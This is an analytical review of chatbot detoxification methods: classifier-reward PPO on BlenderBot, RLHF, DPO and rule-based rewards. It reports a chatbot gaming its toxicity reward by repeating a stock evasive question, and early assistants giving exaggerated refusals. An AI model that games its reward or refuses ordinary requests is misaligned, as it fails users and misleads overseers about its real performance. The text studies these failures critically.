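P is the estimated probability that the reply is toxic. "Perspective" is that tool's score, and "toxic" and "non-toxic" are the two outputs of ToxiGen HateBERT. If a reply gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 on these, in that order, the right-hand side is −0.99 + 3.82 + 0.65 − 0.83 = 2.65, so P is 0.93 and the reply counts as toxic. For a reply with 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the right-hand side is −1.57, so P is 0.17 and the reply counts as non-toxic.

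Perspective has more influence than ToxiGen HateBERT in this formula. If ToxiGen HateBERT's two outputs add up to 1, as they do in both examples, a Perspective score of 0.57 pushes P above 0.5 even when ToxiGen HateBERT gives the reply a 0% chance of being toxic. When the Perspective score is 0, ToxiGen HateBERT has to put that chance at about 97% for P to exceed 0.5. The combination classified 86% of the Surge AI texts correctly, four percentage points more than Perspective alone.

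ToxDialogDefender checks a reply only after the first two classifiers have passed it. Its input is the conversation so far and the new reply, with markers showing where each part begins. According to its Hugging Face page, it has 139 million weights, more than the chatbot it helps to train. It classified 87% of its test examples correctly, with an F1 score of 0.79.

This order makes sense for agreements such as "Ha, so true", but it means that ToxDialogDefender can add a flag and never remove one. For example, the better reply to the user who insulted his foreign neighbours was "Sorry, I got that wrong. Being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy, though." If Perspective gives it 0.2 and ToxiGen HateBERT, because of the words "foreign" and "lazy", gives it 0.7 toxic and 0.3 non-toxic, then P is 0.56 and the reply gets −1. ToxDialogDefender, the one classifier that could have recognized the reply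 as an objection, never receives it. The researchers had built ToxDialogDefender partly to recognize harmless answers to toxic messages, so this seems to be a design flaw. Running ToxDialogDefender on every reply would have avoided it.

The researchers looked through ToxDialogDefender's errors and found that it also had trouble detecting replies that agree with a toxic comment, the main kind of reply that the other two classifiers can't detect. They looked for patterns in the errors by topic, sentence length and similarity of meaning, but learned little.

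False alarms also add up across the two steps. If each step wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, the reward function wrongly flags almost 10% of them. The researchers report accuracy and F1 scores but no false-positive rates on BlenderBot's replies, so every percentage below includes an unknown share of harmless replies.

### 1.5 million prompts and a small effect from SFT

RL needs prompts that elicit toxic replies, and the researchers looked for them on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board. They followed the method of *Why So Toxic?*, which had tested the same chatbot on posts from that board. In that study, 62% of the chatbot's toxic replies followed posts that were not toxic, so using only openly abusive prompts would have missed most of the toxic replies.

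The board's archive held 139 million posts. A keyword filter reduced these to 12 million by keeping posts that contained terms likely to cause trouble, such as the names of religions, minorities and news channels. From these, the researchers drew 1.5 million posts, guided by the earlier finding that posts with toxicity scores below 0.3 or above 0.6 were the most promising. The chatbot replied to every post once before SFT and once after, and the researchers labelled the replies with the reward function. The table gives the share of posts that drew a toxic reply, broken down by the classifier that detected it.

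| Caught by | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.04% | 4.45% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 6.85% | 5.03% |
| ToxDialogDefender | 8.53% | 4.64% |
| Total | 15.4% | 14.13% |

SFT lowered the total by only 1.3 percentage points, about 19,000 of 1.5 million posts, while the share that Perspective detected rose more than a hundredfold.

The 0.04% is hard to believe. In *Why So Toxic?*, Perspective alone marked 8.4% of this chatbot's replies to the board as toxic, about 200 times that rate. The two studies chose their posts differently and generated the replies with different search methods, but neither difference looks big enough to explain the gap. The low figure may come from how the researchers divided the flags between Perspective and ToxiGen HateBERT. The regression gives one joint verdict, and they don't explain how they attributed it to either classifier.

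If the rise is real, it may be because the chatbot learned from *ProsocialDialog* to object to offensive remarks and Perspective misclassified the objections as insults, an error Kim and colleagues suspected in their own classifier. In that case, SFT helped more than the total suggests. However, flags from ToxDialogDefender, which was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, fell the most. If SFT also used that dataset, the chatbot may have learned a style that this classifier associates with safe replies. Reading a few hundred of the replies would have largely settled the matter.

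### PPO and its results

For RL, the researchers first considered Hugging Face's library, TRL, but its estimate of the KL divergence kept falling below zero with models that shared BlenderBot's architecture. A true KL divergence can't be negative, and subtracting a negative penalty increases the policy's reward. They switched to RL4LMs, a library for training language models with RL that Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues introduced in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022).

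The run lasted 100 epochs of 12,800 steps each, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of one millionth. The program made four training passes over each set of new replies. In RL4LMs, one step is one token, so if replies average 20 tokens, an epoch covers about 640 replies.

The KL penalty had a coefficient β of 0.2 and a target divergence of 0.5. This β is low for rewards of +1 and −1. The policy could make a clean reply about 22,000 times more likely than it was under the reference model before the penalty cancelled the reply's two-point advantage over a toxic one. The researchers describe β as fixed, but a target is normally used to raise β when the policy drifts too far, and RL4LMs can do this. Either way, the penalty didn't keep the policy close to the reference model. The researchers considered 100 epochs sufficient because by then the chatbot had moved too far from its original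 distribution.

To save computing power, they used between 100,000 and 140,000 of the prompts and set aside a fifth for testing. They tried three set-ups, which differed in the share of training prompts known to draw toxic replies (20% or 50%) and in how the policy generated replies during training (greedy search or sampling). Greedy search always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks at random, here from the 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7. All the tests used greedy search. The last two columns give median scores for coherence (DEAM) and for grammar and style (GRUEN), both on a scale from 0 to 1.

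| Chatbot | Toxic replies on the test set | DEAM | GRUEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 23.91% | 0.9876 | 0.8161 |
| RL, 20% toxic mix, greedy search | 10.89% | 0.9895 | 0.8247 |
| RL, 20% toxic mix, sampling | 4.9% | 0.9908 | 0.8392 |
| RL, 50% toxic mix, greedy search | 5.87% | 0.9911 | 0.8465 |

With the same mix of prompts, sampling cut the toxic rate to less than half the rate under greedy search. This is expected, because under greedy search the policy gives a prompt the same reply every time until its weights change, so it never produces a slightly less likely reply that might be better. The balanced mix helped greedy search almost as much, probably because it supplied two and a half times as many toxic replies to learn from. Nobody ran the fourth combination, sampling with a balanced mix.

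The gap between 4.9% and 5.87% is too small to rank those two set-ups. The test set of at least 20,000 prompts was large enough, but the researchers report only one result per set-up, and RL results can vary with the random seed. Ramamurthy and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over several seeds for this kind of comparison.

Ramamurthy and colleagues also found it critical to generate replies the same way during training and testing. Here, the chatbot trained with sampling did best even though it was tested with greedy decoding. However, a greedy test only covers the single most likely reply to each prompt. If a developer deployed this chatbot with sampling, users would also get less likely replies, and the toxic rate could be higher than 4.9%.

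### Why 14.13% became 23.91%

The toxic reply rates of 14.13% and 23.91% both describe the same chatbot, after SFT and before RL. The first is the rate across all 1.5 million posts, and the second is the rate on the smaller test set, which evidently contained a higher proportion of difficult posts. For example, if 141 of 1,000 posts draw toxic replies, keeping all 141 but only 449 of the others raises the rate to 23.9%.

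The researchers did not run the original BlenderBot on the test set, so the combined effect of SFT and RL is unknown, and subtracting 4.9% from 15.4% does not give it. They also didn't try RL without SFT. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the combination usually beat either method alone, but the exception among their seven tasks was casual conversation, where RL did better without SFT first. On this evidence, SFT may have contributed very little to the final result.

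The selection also makes RL look more effective than it is. If the test set over-represents posts on which this chatbot failed, almost any change to its weights will turn some of those failures into clean replies. Extra training with a random reward would probably have lowered the 23.91% a little too, and such a run would have measured by how much.

### The stock question

The policy improved most in the first 10 to 20 epochs. After that, its replies depended less on the user's message and began to repeat one pattern: "I'm not sure what you're talking about. What do you mean by ... ?"

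The researchers call this overfitting and say that the chatbot was replicating patterns from its training data. It looks more like a policy exploiting its reward, because PPO doesn't train the chatbot to imitate the text in the data. Like other evasive replies, the stock question earns +1 after almost any message, while a thoughtful objection sometimes earns −1 because a classifier mislabels it. RL therefore rewarded the kind of generic reply that SFT was supposed to reduce.

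It is unclear how much of the fall in toxicity came from this question, because the researchers don't report how often the chatbot asked it or which epoch their final figures come from. A chatbot that sent it in reply to four in five prompts, chosen at random, and otherwise replied exactly as before would have a toxic rate of 4.8% (a fifth of 23.91%), almost the same as the best result in the table. The real chatbot was probably not that repetitive, at least around epoch 10 or 20. Still, the headline result doesn't show whether it learned to answer hostile people or to avoid them.

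The two quality scores were meant to rule this out, and both rose slightly. Neither is suited to the job.

DEAM is a classifier that estimates how likely a conversation is to be coherent. Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained it on human conversations and damaged copies of them. They damaged some copies by adding contradictions or irrelevant words, and others by removing questions and details, since people who stop asking questions seem less engaged. DEAM may therefore give a high score to a chatbot that keeps asking "What do you mean by that?", particularly if the chatbot replaces "that" with a word from the user's message. DEAM's correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.47 on one collection of conversations and 0.19 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

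The chatbot's median DEAM score also had almost no room to rise. It was 0.9876 before RL and at most 0.9911 afterwards. Because the score is a median, nearly half of the replies could have been incoherent without lowering it much.

GRUEN is even less able to detect the collapse. Zhu and Bhat (2020), in *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text*, designed it to score a text on its own, without the user's message. It penalizes repetition only between sentences of the same text, so a chatbot could send one grammatical reply to 20,000 people and get a good score every time. On three sets of replies from task-oriented dialogue systems, such as hotel and restaurant assistants, GRUEN's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. The chatbot's GRUEN score rose from 0.8161 to as much as 0.8465, as one would expect if short, tidy stock phrases had replaced its messier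 sentences.

### Who graded the test

The researchers do not name a separate classifier for the toxicity column. They describe DEAM and GRUEN as extra measures that played no part in training, which implies that the toxicity measure did. The toxicity scores therefore very likely came from the reward function, which the researchers had also used to label the prompts from which they built the training and test sets. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the same circularity in work with Perspective, though here it involves three classifiers.

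The 4.9% is therefore best read as the share of replies that still failed the reward function after the chatbot had trained on it. It shows that PPO optimized the reward, but it is a much weaker measure of toxicity, because any agreement that ToxDialogDefender missed earned +1 in training and then counted as clean in the test.

The researchers report no human ratings of toxicity, relevance or engagingness that could be used to check this. They print one example of a reply that improved and one that remained toxic after both stages. In their conclusion, they mention measures of informativeness and engagement, but they report no results for either. They also credit sampling with keeping the replies diverse, without giving a figure. They acknowledge that the chatbot could learn to exploit the classifiers and produce unclear or nonsensical text.

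### Checks that would have made the result stronger

The easiest check is to count repeated replies. A short script could calculate what share of the test replies begin with "I'm not sure what you're talking about", for the chatbot after SFT and after every tenth epoch of RL. RL4LMs already includes measures of diversity, such as the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total. A fall in the toxic rate to 5% by epoch 20 would be impressive if that reply stayed rare, but if it became more common as the toxic rate fell, the chatbot would mostly have learned to avoid responding to what the user said.

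Human ratings would have added the most. Raters could have read 500 replies from each of the four chatbots, in shuffled order and with the surrounding conversation, and marked each reply as toxic, evasive or a proper answer. With 500 replies, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points for a rate of 24% and 1.9 for a rate of 5%, so this sample would be large enough to confirm or refute a drop from 24% to 5%. Ramamurthy and colleagues used three raters per text. On two of their five tasks, automatic scores showed a gain from adding PPO to SFT but human raters did not see one, possibly because the policy had learned to exploit those scores.

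All the chatbots, including the original BlenderBot, should also have answered the same new prompts, chosen without regard to how any of them had replied before. That would have given a comparable figure for each stage. Adding some friendly conversations would have shown whether the chatbots had started asking the stock question of users who weren't hostile, which is quite possible when every training prompt comes from 4chan.

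Anyone with the saved replies can still do some of this, but no one will be able to repeat the training once Jigsaw switches off Perspective, whose score has the largest weight in the reward.

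## Training from preferences between replies

In the BlenderBot run, the stock question usually received the same +1 reward as a thoughtful objection, because neither reply was toxic. Preference pairs can distinguish the two, since the people choosing between the replies read the whole conversation.

### Collecting the pairs

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its pairs. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model of 52 billion weights. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked one to continue the conversation. Some workers asked for help with everyday tasks and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others did "red-teaming", trying to provoke harmful replies such as toxic language or advice on robbing a bank. They picked the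 more harmful reply, and training treated the other one as better. The first batch of data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

Ranking several replies at once produces pairs faster. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking K replies gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model trained on it overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs for each prompt together.

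### From choices to a reward

Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a number r and assumes that

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If two replies have equal scores, each wins half the time. A reply that scores 1 higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher wins 95% of the time. Chess ratings use the same formula, with one unit of r equal to about 174 rating points.

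A reward model is a language model that outputs this one number instead of probabilities for the next token. For each pair, its loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the user calls the chatbot as lazy as his foreign neighbours, a rater prefers "Sorry, I got that wrong. Being foreign doesn't make anyone lazy, though" to "I don't know what you mean." The loss is 1.31 if the reward model scores the evasive reply one point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 0.31 if it scores the preferred reply one point higher. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that nobody has rated, and PPO can use its score in place of the classifier's.

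The reward can reflect anything that raters notice, including relevance, tone and what the user said earlier. It also captures some of what a toxicity classifier measures. Bai and colleagues' reward model scored chatbot replies from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset significantly lower when crowdworkers had marked them as harmful, although it had not been trained on that dataset.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. If both replies in a pair are insults, the rater can only mark the milder one as better. The reward model can't learn from that pair that both are unacceptable, whereas a toxicity classifier would flag both.

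The reward also depends on how many raters prefer a reply, not how much it matters to them. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the evasive reply and 40% prefer the objection. The formula then gives the evasive reply a reward that is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. Under the KL-penalised optimum from the section on classifier rewards, training multiplies the evasive reply's odds by exp(0.41/β). Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02, so this factor is more than 600 million. Real training stops far short of the optimum but pushes in that direction, so the chatbot can end up almost always giving a reply that only a narrow majority of raters preferred.

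Raters often disagree about which reply is better. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%. The choice of raters and the instructions they follow can therefore matter a great deal.

### How raters' instructions shape the chatbot

While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. If a user asked for something offensive, a contractor following these instructions would tend to prefer the reply that supplied it. For the final evaluation, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

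Anthropic's red-teaming instructions had workers always continue with the more harmful reply, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few of skilful answers to hostile users, especially after the first turn. Replying "I can't answer that" was enough to get a high reward. Early versions of the chatbot gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

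Bai and colleagues had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a chatbot that explains what is wrong with a request and tries to talk the user out of it. They reduced their chatbot's evasiveness by using more helpfulness prompts in RL, and they recommended that others ask workers to pick the best reply instead of the worst. Human preferences can therefore produce much the same evasiveness as a toxicity classifier if raters rarely see or choose a good objection. OpenAI's later "safe completions" also try to avoid blanket refusals.

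### InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2 Chat

These three systems date from 2022 and 2023, and developers have long since replaced them, but they established the methods that later chatbots build on.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three steps. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts. For the final version, OpenAI also mixed in ordinary training on GPT-3's original data to keep skills that PPO had weakened. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies over GPT-3's 85% of the time.

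To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had the models complete 5,000 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly from harmless to very toxic. The table gives the average Perspective score for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters.

| Instruction before the half-sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | SFT, then PPO | InstructGPT (PPO plus original data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
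| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, SFT lowered the toxicity score slightly and RL raised it again, so InstructGPT ended up no less toxic than GPT-3. Its score was 16% below GPT-3's with the respectful instruction and 40% above with the offensive one. RL had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which is what the contractors were told to reward.

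The SFT model has the best toxicity score in the table when given no instruction, but part of that advantage may come from poor completions. Human raters also found it the least toxic, yet they judged that its completions fitted the half-sentences worst and ranked them last overall. The researchers suspect that it often wrote very short or broken text.

The respectful row is the most relevant to chatbot developers, since they can put such an instruction before every conversation. However, a user can then add an offensive one, and the experiment didn't test which instruction the model would follow.

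Anthropic trained a model to behave as though every conversation began with examples of a helpful, harmless assistant, without using SFT on human-written replies. It then trained that model further with PPO against a reward model. Crowdworkers compared the resulting chatbots with one another, so the results rank the chatbots but don't measure how often each gave toxic replies. The crowdworkers found chatbots trained only for helpfulness far easier to provoke into harmful replies than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were also very helpful.

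Both kinds of data were necessary because a reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the red-teaming pairs, meaning it usually preferred the more harmful reply. This must be partly because red-teamers also asked for help with crimes, where a useful answer is a harmful one. The result is therefore weaker evidence about insults than about dangerous advice, but it shows that rewarding helpfulness alone won't make a chatbot harmless.

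*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's chat models of all sizes produced "effectively zero" toxic text when tested on prompts from ToxiGen. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) notes that Meta relied on this dataset to judge how well its safety measures had worked.

Other tests found some toxicity in Llama 2 Chat. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024), the largest version had the lowest overall toxicity score of the models compared, at 17.9. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that 9.3% of outputs from the smallest Llama 2 were toxic before chat training and 6.3% after, a drop of about a third.

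Llama 2 Chat's result also came from other safety training besides preferences, which *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) lists. Meta fine-tuned the model on adversarial prompts paired with safe replies. It also had the model write replies under a safety instruction, then fine-tuned it on those replies with the instruction removed.

### Whether preference training is enough by itself

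InstructGPT's results without an instruction suggest that preference training does little to reduce toxicity. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) also suggests this. It measured toxicity after each stage of training and found a slight rise after SFT and a slight fall after PPO or DPO, but none of these changes was statistically significant.

The chatbot's toxicity probably changed little because the chosen and rejected replies in the training pairs differed little in toxicity. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen replies above 0.5, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. So in every 100 pairs, raters chose a clean reply over a toxic one only about three more times than they did the reverse. Nearly all the remaining pairs trained the model on something else, such as accuracy or detail.

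Preference training can reduce toxicity more when raters judge harmlessness on prompts that invite toxic replies. *HRLAIF* (2024) used an AI judge in place of human raters and tested the chatbot on 6,500 toxic prompts about minority groups. A classifier flagged 1.84% of replies after SFT (about 120) and 0.76% after RL (about 49). A refined version of the method reached 0.61% (about 40) at the same point in training, but the difference is too small to show that it was better.

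So the claim is fair for general-purpose preferences but not for preference training in general. To check before training, a developer can count the pairs that compare a toxic reply with a clean one. If there are only a few in every hundred, training probably won't change the rate of toxic replies much, however many pairs there are in total.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preference pairs with no reward model and no RL. They started from the KL-penalised optimum, in which the ideal policy is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

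r(x, y) = β log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Every policy is thus the ideal policy for some reward, and this equation identifies that reward. Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Call the logarithm of policy divided by reference a reply's log-ratio. The reward model's loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

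loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)])

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later in training, the better reply to the insult about the neighbours has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and "Ha, so true" has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the loss is −log sigmoid(0.1 × 5) = −log 0.62 = 0.47.

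Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, because their difference is also 5, but the better reply would then have only 37% of its original probability. The lost probability must go to replies outside the pair, which could include "I don't know what you mean". Some developers add the SFT loss to the DPO loss because the SFT loss rises when the better reply becomes less likely. *Adversarial DPO* changes the loss in another way to limit side effects such as evasiveness, which the next section covers.

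The loss also never reaches zero. With β at 0.1, the log-ratios have to differ by 29 before the formula gives the chosen reply a 95% chance of being preferred. DPO therefore keeps widening the gap between replies that it already ranks correctly, though more weakly as the gap grows, so the number of passes through the data matters as well as β. In experiments by Cheruvu and colleagues, lowering β or adding passes reduced toxic replies further but made the chatbot worse at predicting ordinary conversation. A low loss also does not show whether the model has lost its ability to write toxic text or only stopped using it. Researchers have examined the model's neurons to try to find out.

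### Choosing between PPO and DPO

DPO needs less memory and computing than PPO. PPO keeps up to four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function), and it is slow because the policy has to generate new replies throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on existing replies. For the largest InstructGPT model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), and PPO with pretraining data mixed in took 60, which is under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

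DPO also tends to be more stable than PPO, because it is ordinary training on a fixed dataset. When Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO without pretraining data on their two smaller models, every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Bai and colleagues stopped some of their runs early because of instability and found small models the hardest to keep stable.

PPO has the advantage of training on replies the chatbot writes during training. In DPO, the rejected replies may come from another model or from people, and making a reply less likely achieves little if the chatbot would almost never have written it. DPO also can't correct a bad habit that appears during training, such as a stock evasive reply that is in none of the pairs.

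As PPO changes the chatbot, it writes replies unlike any that the raters saw, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. To deal with this, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies from their latest chatbots and then retrained, roughly once a week. To test the benefit, they trained one chatbot on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but the reasoning also applies to toxicity. Developers who use DPO can also collect new pairs of replies between rounds of training.

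Reward models can also help detect over-optimisation. The same researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and ran PPO against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in PPO gave higher scores than the other. A developer could stop training at that point. The check can't detect mistakes that both halves share, such as a general preference among the raters for refusals.

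### Replacement replies and DPO with a biased classifier

DPO needs a toxic reply and a better one for each prompt, and a toxicity classifier can help find the toxic ones. *Optimus* tests what happens when that classifier misses many of them. Cheruvu and colleagues consider a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on conversations from an untrusted source, some of which are toxic.

Their method first uses a classifier to flag toxic examples and a language model to write an empathetic replacement for each flagged reply. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data, as in the replacement method that Xu and colleagues tried on BlenderBot. Finally, the developer uses DPO to train the chatbot on pairs that each contain a replacement and the toxic reply it replaced.

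The hardest test used the smallest Llama 2 Chat and 22,000 training examples, a tenth of them toxic in ways that depend on context. In the toxic examples, the reply agreed with a toxic message, expressed a biased opinion about a group, or ignored signs that the user was at risk. The last of these falls outside the definition of toxicity used here. After fine-tuning on this data with no protection, the model gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic messages, compared with 13.1% after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The table shows the rates with each classifier.

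| Classifier that flagged the data | Flagged examples deleted | SFT on replacements | SFT on replacements, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, asked whether it is safe to continue | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

Most of the improvement came from SFT on the replacements, and DPO then roughly halved the remaining rate of toxic replies. DPO alone was not enough. With Llama 2 Chat as the classifier, relying on DPO without the replacements in the fine-tuning data gave a rate of 30.9%.

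The replies also improved in categories that Perspective mostly missed, but by less. Perspective caught 84% of the training examples that agreed with toxic messages, and DPO cut such replies by two thirds, from 8.9% to 3.0%. Perspective caught only 20% of the examples that ignored a user at risk, and DPO cut those replies by 40%, from 31.8% to 19.0%. What the chatbot learned from the flagged examples carried over only partly to the kinds of replies that Perspective mostly missed.

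The researchers then deliberately weakened the classifier and concluded that their method still works when the classifier misses 85% of a category. Their figures support this for biased opinions and ignored risks, where the overall toxic-reply rate stayed near or below the 13.1% measured with clean data. They don't support it for agreement with toxic messages, an important exception because this is the most common category. The overall rate was 46% when the classifier missed 85% of those examples, and still 28.3% when it missed 55%.

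All these rates are probably too low, since the classifier that graded the replies detected only about 60% of toxic ones in its own test. It was also trained on the same toxic datasets the researchers used to corrupt the chatbot, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Once the replacements were ready, SFT and DPO together took only 2.5 hours on two graphics processors, compared with 1.2 hours for plain fine-tuning.

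### Pairs from the model's own rewrites

A chatbot can also produce both halves of each pair itself. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026), a model first writes freely and then lists the expressions in its own output that it labels toxic. The most frequent ones become a list of warning signs. The model then responds to 20,000 prompts from ToxiGen, and the program compares each new word with the list. When a word matches, the model checks whether the sentence so far is toxic. If it is, the model rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. The original and the rewrite form a pair for DPO.

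This is possible because models recognize toxic text much more reliably than they avoid writing it. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged only 1.1% of the harmless sentences in ToxiGen and missed none of the toxic ones. But when Llama responded to ToxiGen prompts, Perspective gave 39.5% of the responses a toxicity score above 0.5.

The table compares DPO on each model's own rewrites with training on two existing sets of pairs: ParaDetox, which people curated, and DetoxLLM, which ChatGPT generated. The figures show the share of replies to 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts that were toxic.

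| Model | Before | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The models' own rewrites worked best every time. One explanation is that these models had written the rejected replies themselves, so making those replies rarer had a direct effect. But the rewrites also came from the same collection of prompts as the test, unlike the other two datasets. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 6,000 prompts to their method and to CMD, an older method that uses Perspective and a separate model to repair toxic passages. The share of toxic replies fell from 26.8% to 11.4% with the model's own rewrites and to 14.4% with CMD, a much smaller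 advantage than the rewrites had over the other two datasets.

A model that judges its own replies can't correct problems it doesn't detect. If a reply that expresses agreement, such as "Ha, so true", contains no word on the list, the program doesn't send it to the model for judgment, so it never becomes part of a preference pair. The worst replies also barely improved, as the highest Perspective score stayed above 90% for all four models.

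The starting figure of 39.5% is much higher than the 4.1% toxic share that *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* reports for the same Llama 3.1 chat model. ToxiGen's prompts are hostile statements about minorities, and Perspective may have flagged some replies that objected to them. Neither figure is the model's general toxicity rate.

### AI judges, written rules and separate scores

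Developers now often get preferences from a language model, as *HRLAIF* did, because a model can compare millions of replies at low cost and apply the same instructions to each. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early example from late 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a model chooses which of two replies better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model in the usual way. The principles replace the raters' instructions, and people can at least inspect them, whereas Bai and colleagues had largely let each crowdworker decide what "harmful" meant. However, the model's biases affect every comparison, and a larger dataset doesn't average them out as it might the quirks of individual raters.

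Rules can also produce a reward directly. In the approach OpenAI described in 2024, a language model checks each reply against short statements, and each true statement raises or lowers the reward. Suppose a developer gives −3 if the reply endorses an insult, −0.5 if it lectures the user and +1 if it deals with what the user wanted. For the user who insulted his neighbours, "Ha, so true" gets −3 and "I don't know what you mean" gets 0, although a toxicity score would rank that evasive reply first. A long lecture that ends with the right answer gets +0.5, and the better reply gets +1.

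If the chatbot starts lecturing people, the developer can change one number and train again without collecting new pairs. But anything the rules don't cover has no effect on the reward. With these three rules, a reply that insults the user for asking and then answers the question correctly would get +1, unless the judge counts the insult as a lecture.

Many developers also score helpfulness and safety separately. Llama 2 Chat, for example, had a reward model specifically for safety. With one combined score, a reply's usefulness can outweigh an insult in it. Suppose an insulting reply scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and a polite but less detailed one scores 0.5 and 0.4. If the developer adds the scores, the insulting reply gets 1.0 and the polite one gets 0.9. If the developer ignores helpfulness whenever the safety score is below zero, the insulting reply gets −2 and the polite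 one still gets 0.9. Separate scores also make it easier to notice when a chatbot becomes safer only by becoming less useful.

Training of this kind is no longer limited to the largest companies. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tested a range of models and found that most had relatively low toxicity, with no substantial difference between models that anyone can download and models that companies keep private.

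## Effects on fluency, directness and engagingness

A chatbot that gives noncommittal replies is rarely toxic. Training can therefore lower the rate of toxic replies while making the chatbot worse to talk to, so developers have to measure reply quality separately.

Training a chatbot to be less toxic can harm five other qualities of its replies. A fluent reply reads like natural, grammatical language, and a coherent one fits the conversation. Variety has to be judged across many replies, since a chatbot can send the same good sentence to everyone. A direct reply answers the user's message, objects to it or openly refuses. Engagingness is how much people say they would like to keep talking to the chatbot.

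### What each measure misses

| Quality | Common measures | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Perplexity, grammar scores | Whether the reply has anything to do with the message |
| Coherence | Trained classifiers, LLM judges | Vague replies that fit almost any message |
| Variety | Share of distinct word pairs, count of repeated replies | Whether the varied replies are any good |
| Directness | Share of replies that people or an LLM judge label evasive | Whether a direct answer is correct or kind |
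| Engagingness | Choices between two chatbots, conversation length, share of users who return | Why people stay |

An evasive reply scores well on most of these measures. "I don't know what you mean" contains nothing toxic, uses common words in a common order, is grammatical and makes sense after almost any message. BlenderBot's stock question scored well for coherence and grammar for the same reasons. Counting repeated replies would detect a chatbot that always uses one sentence, but not one that always changes the subject with varied wording. Friendly test conversations can also hide the problem, as they did with the "baked-in" BlenderBot.

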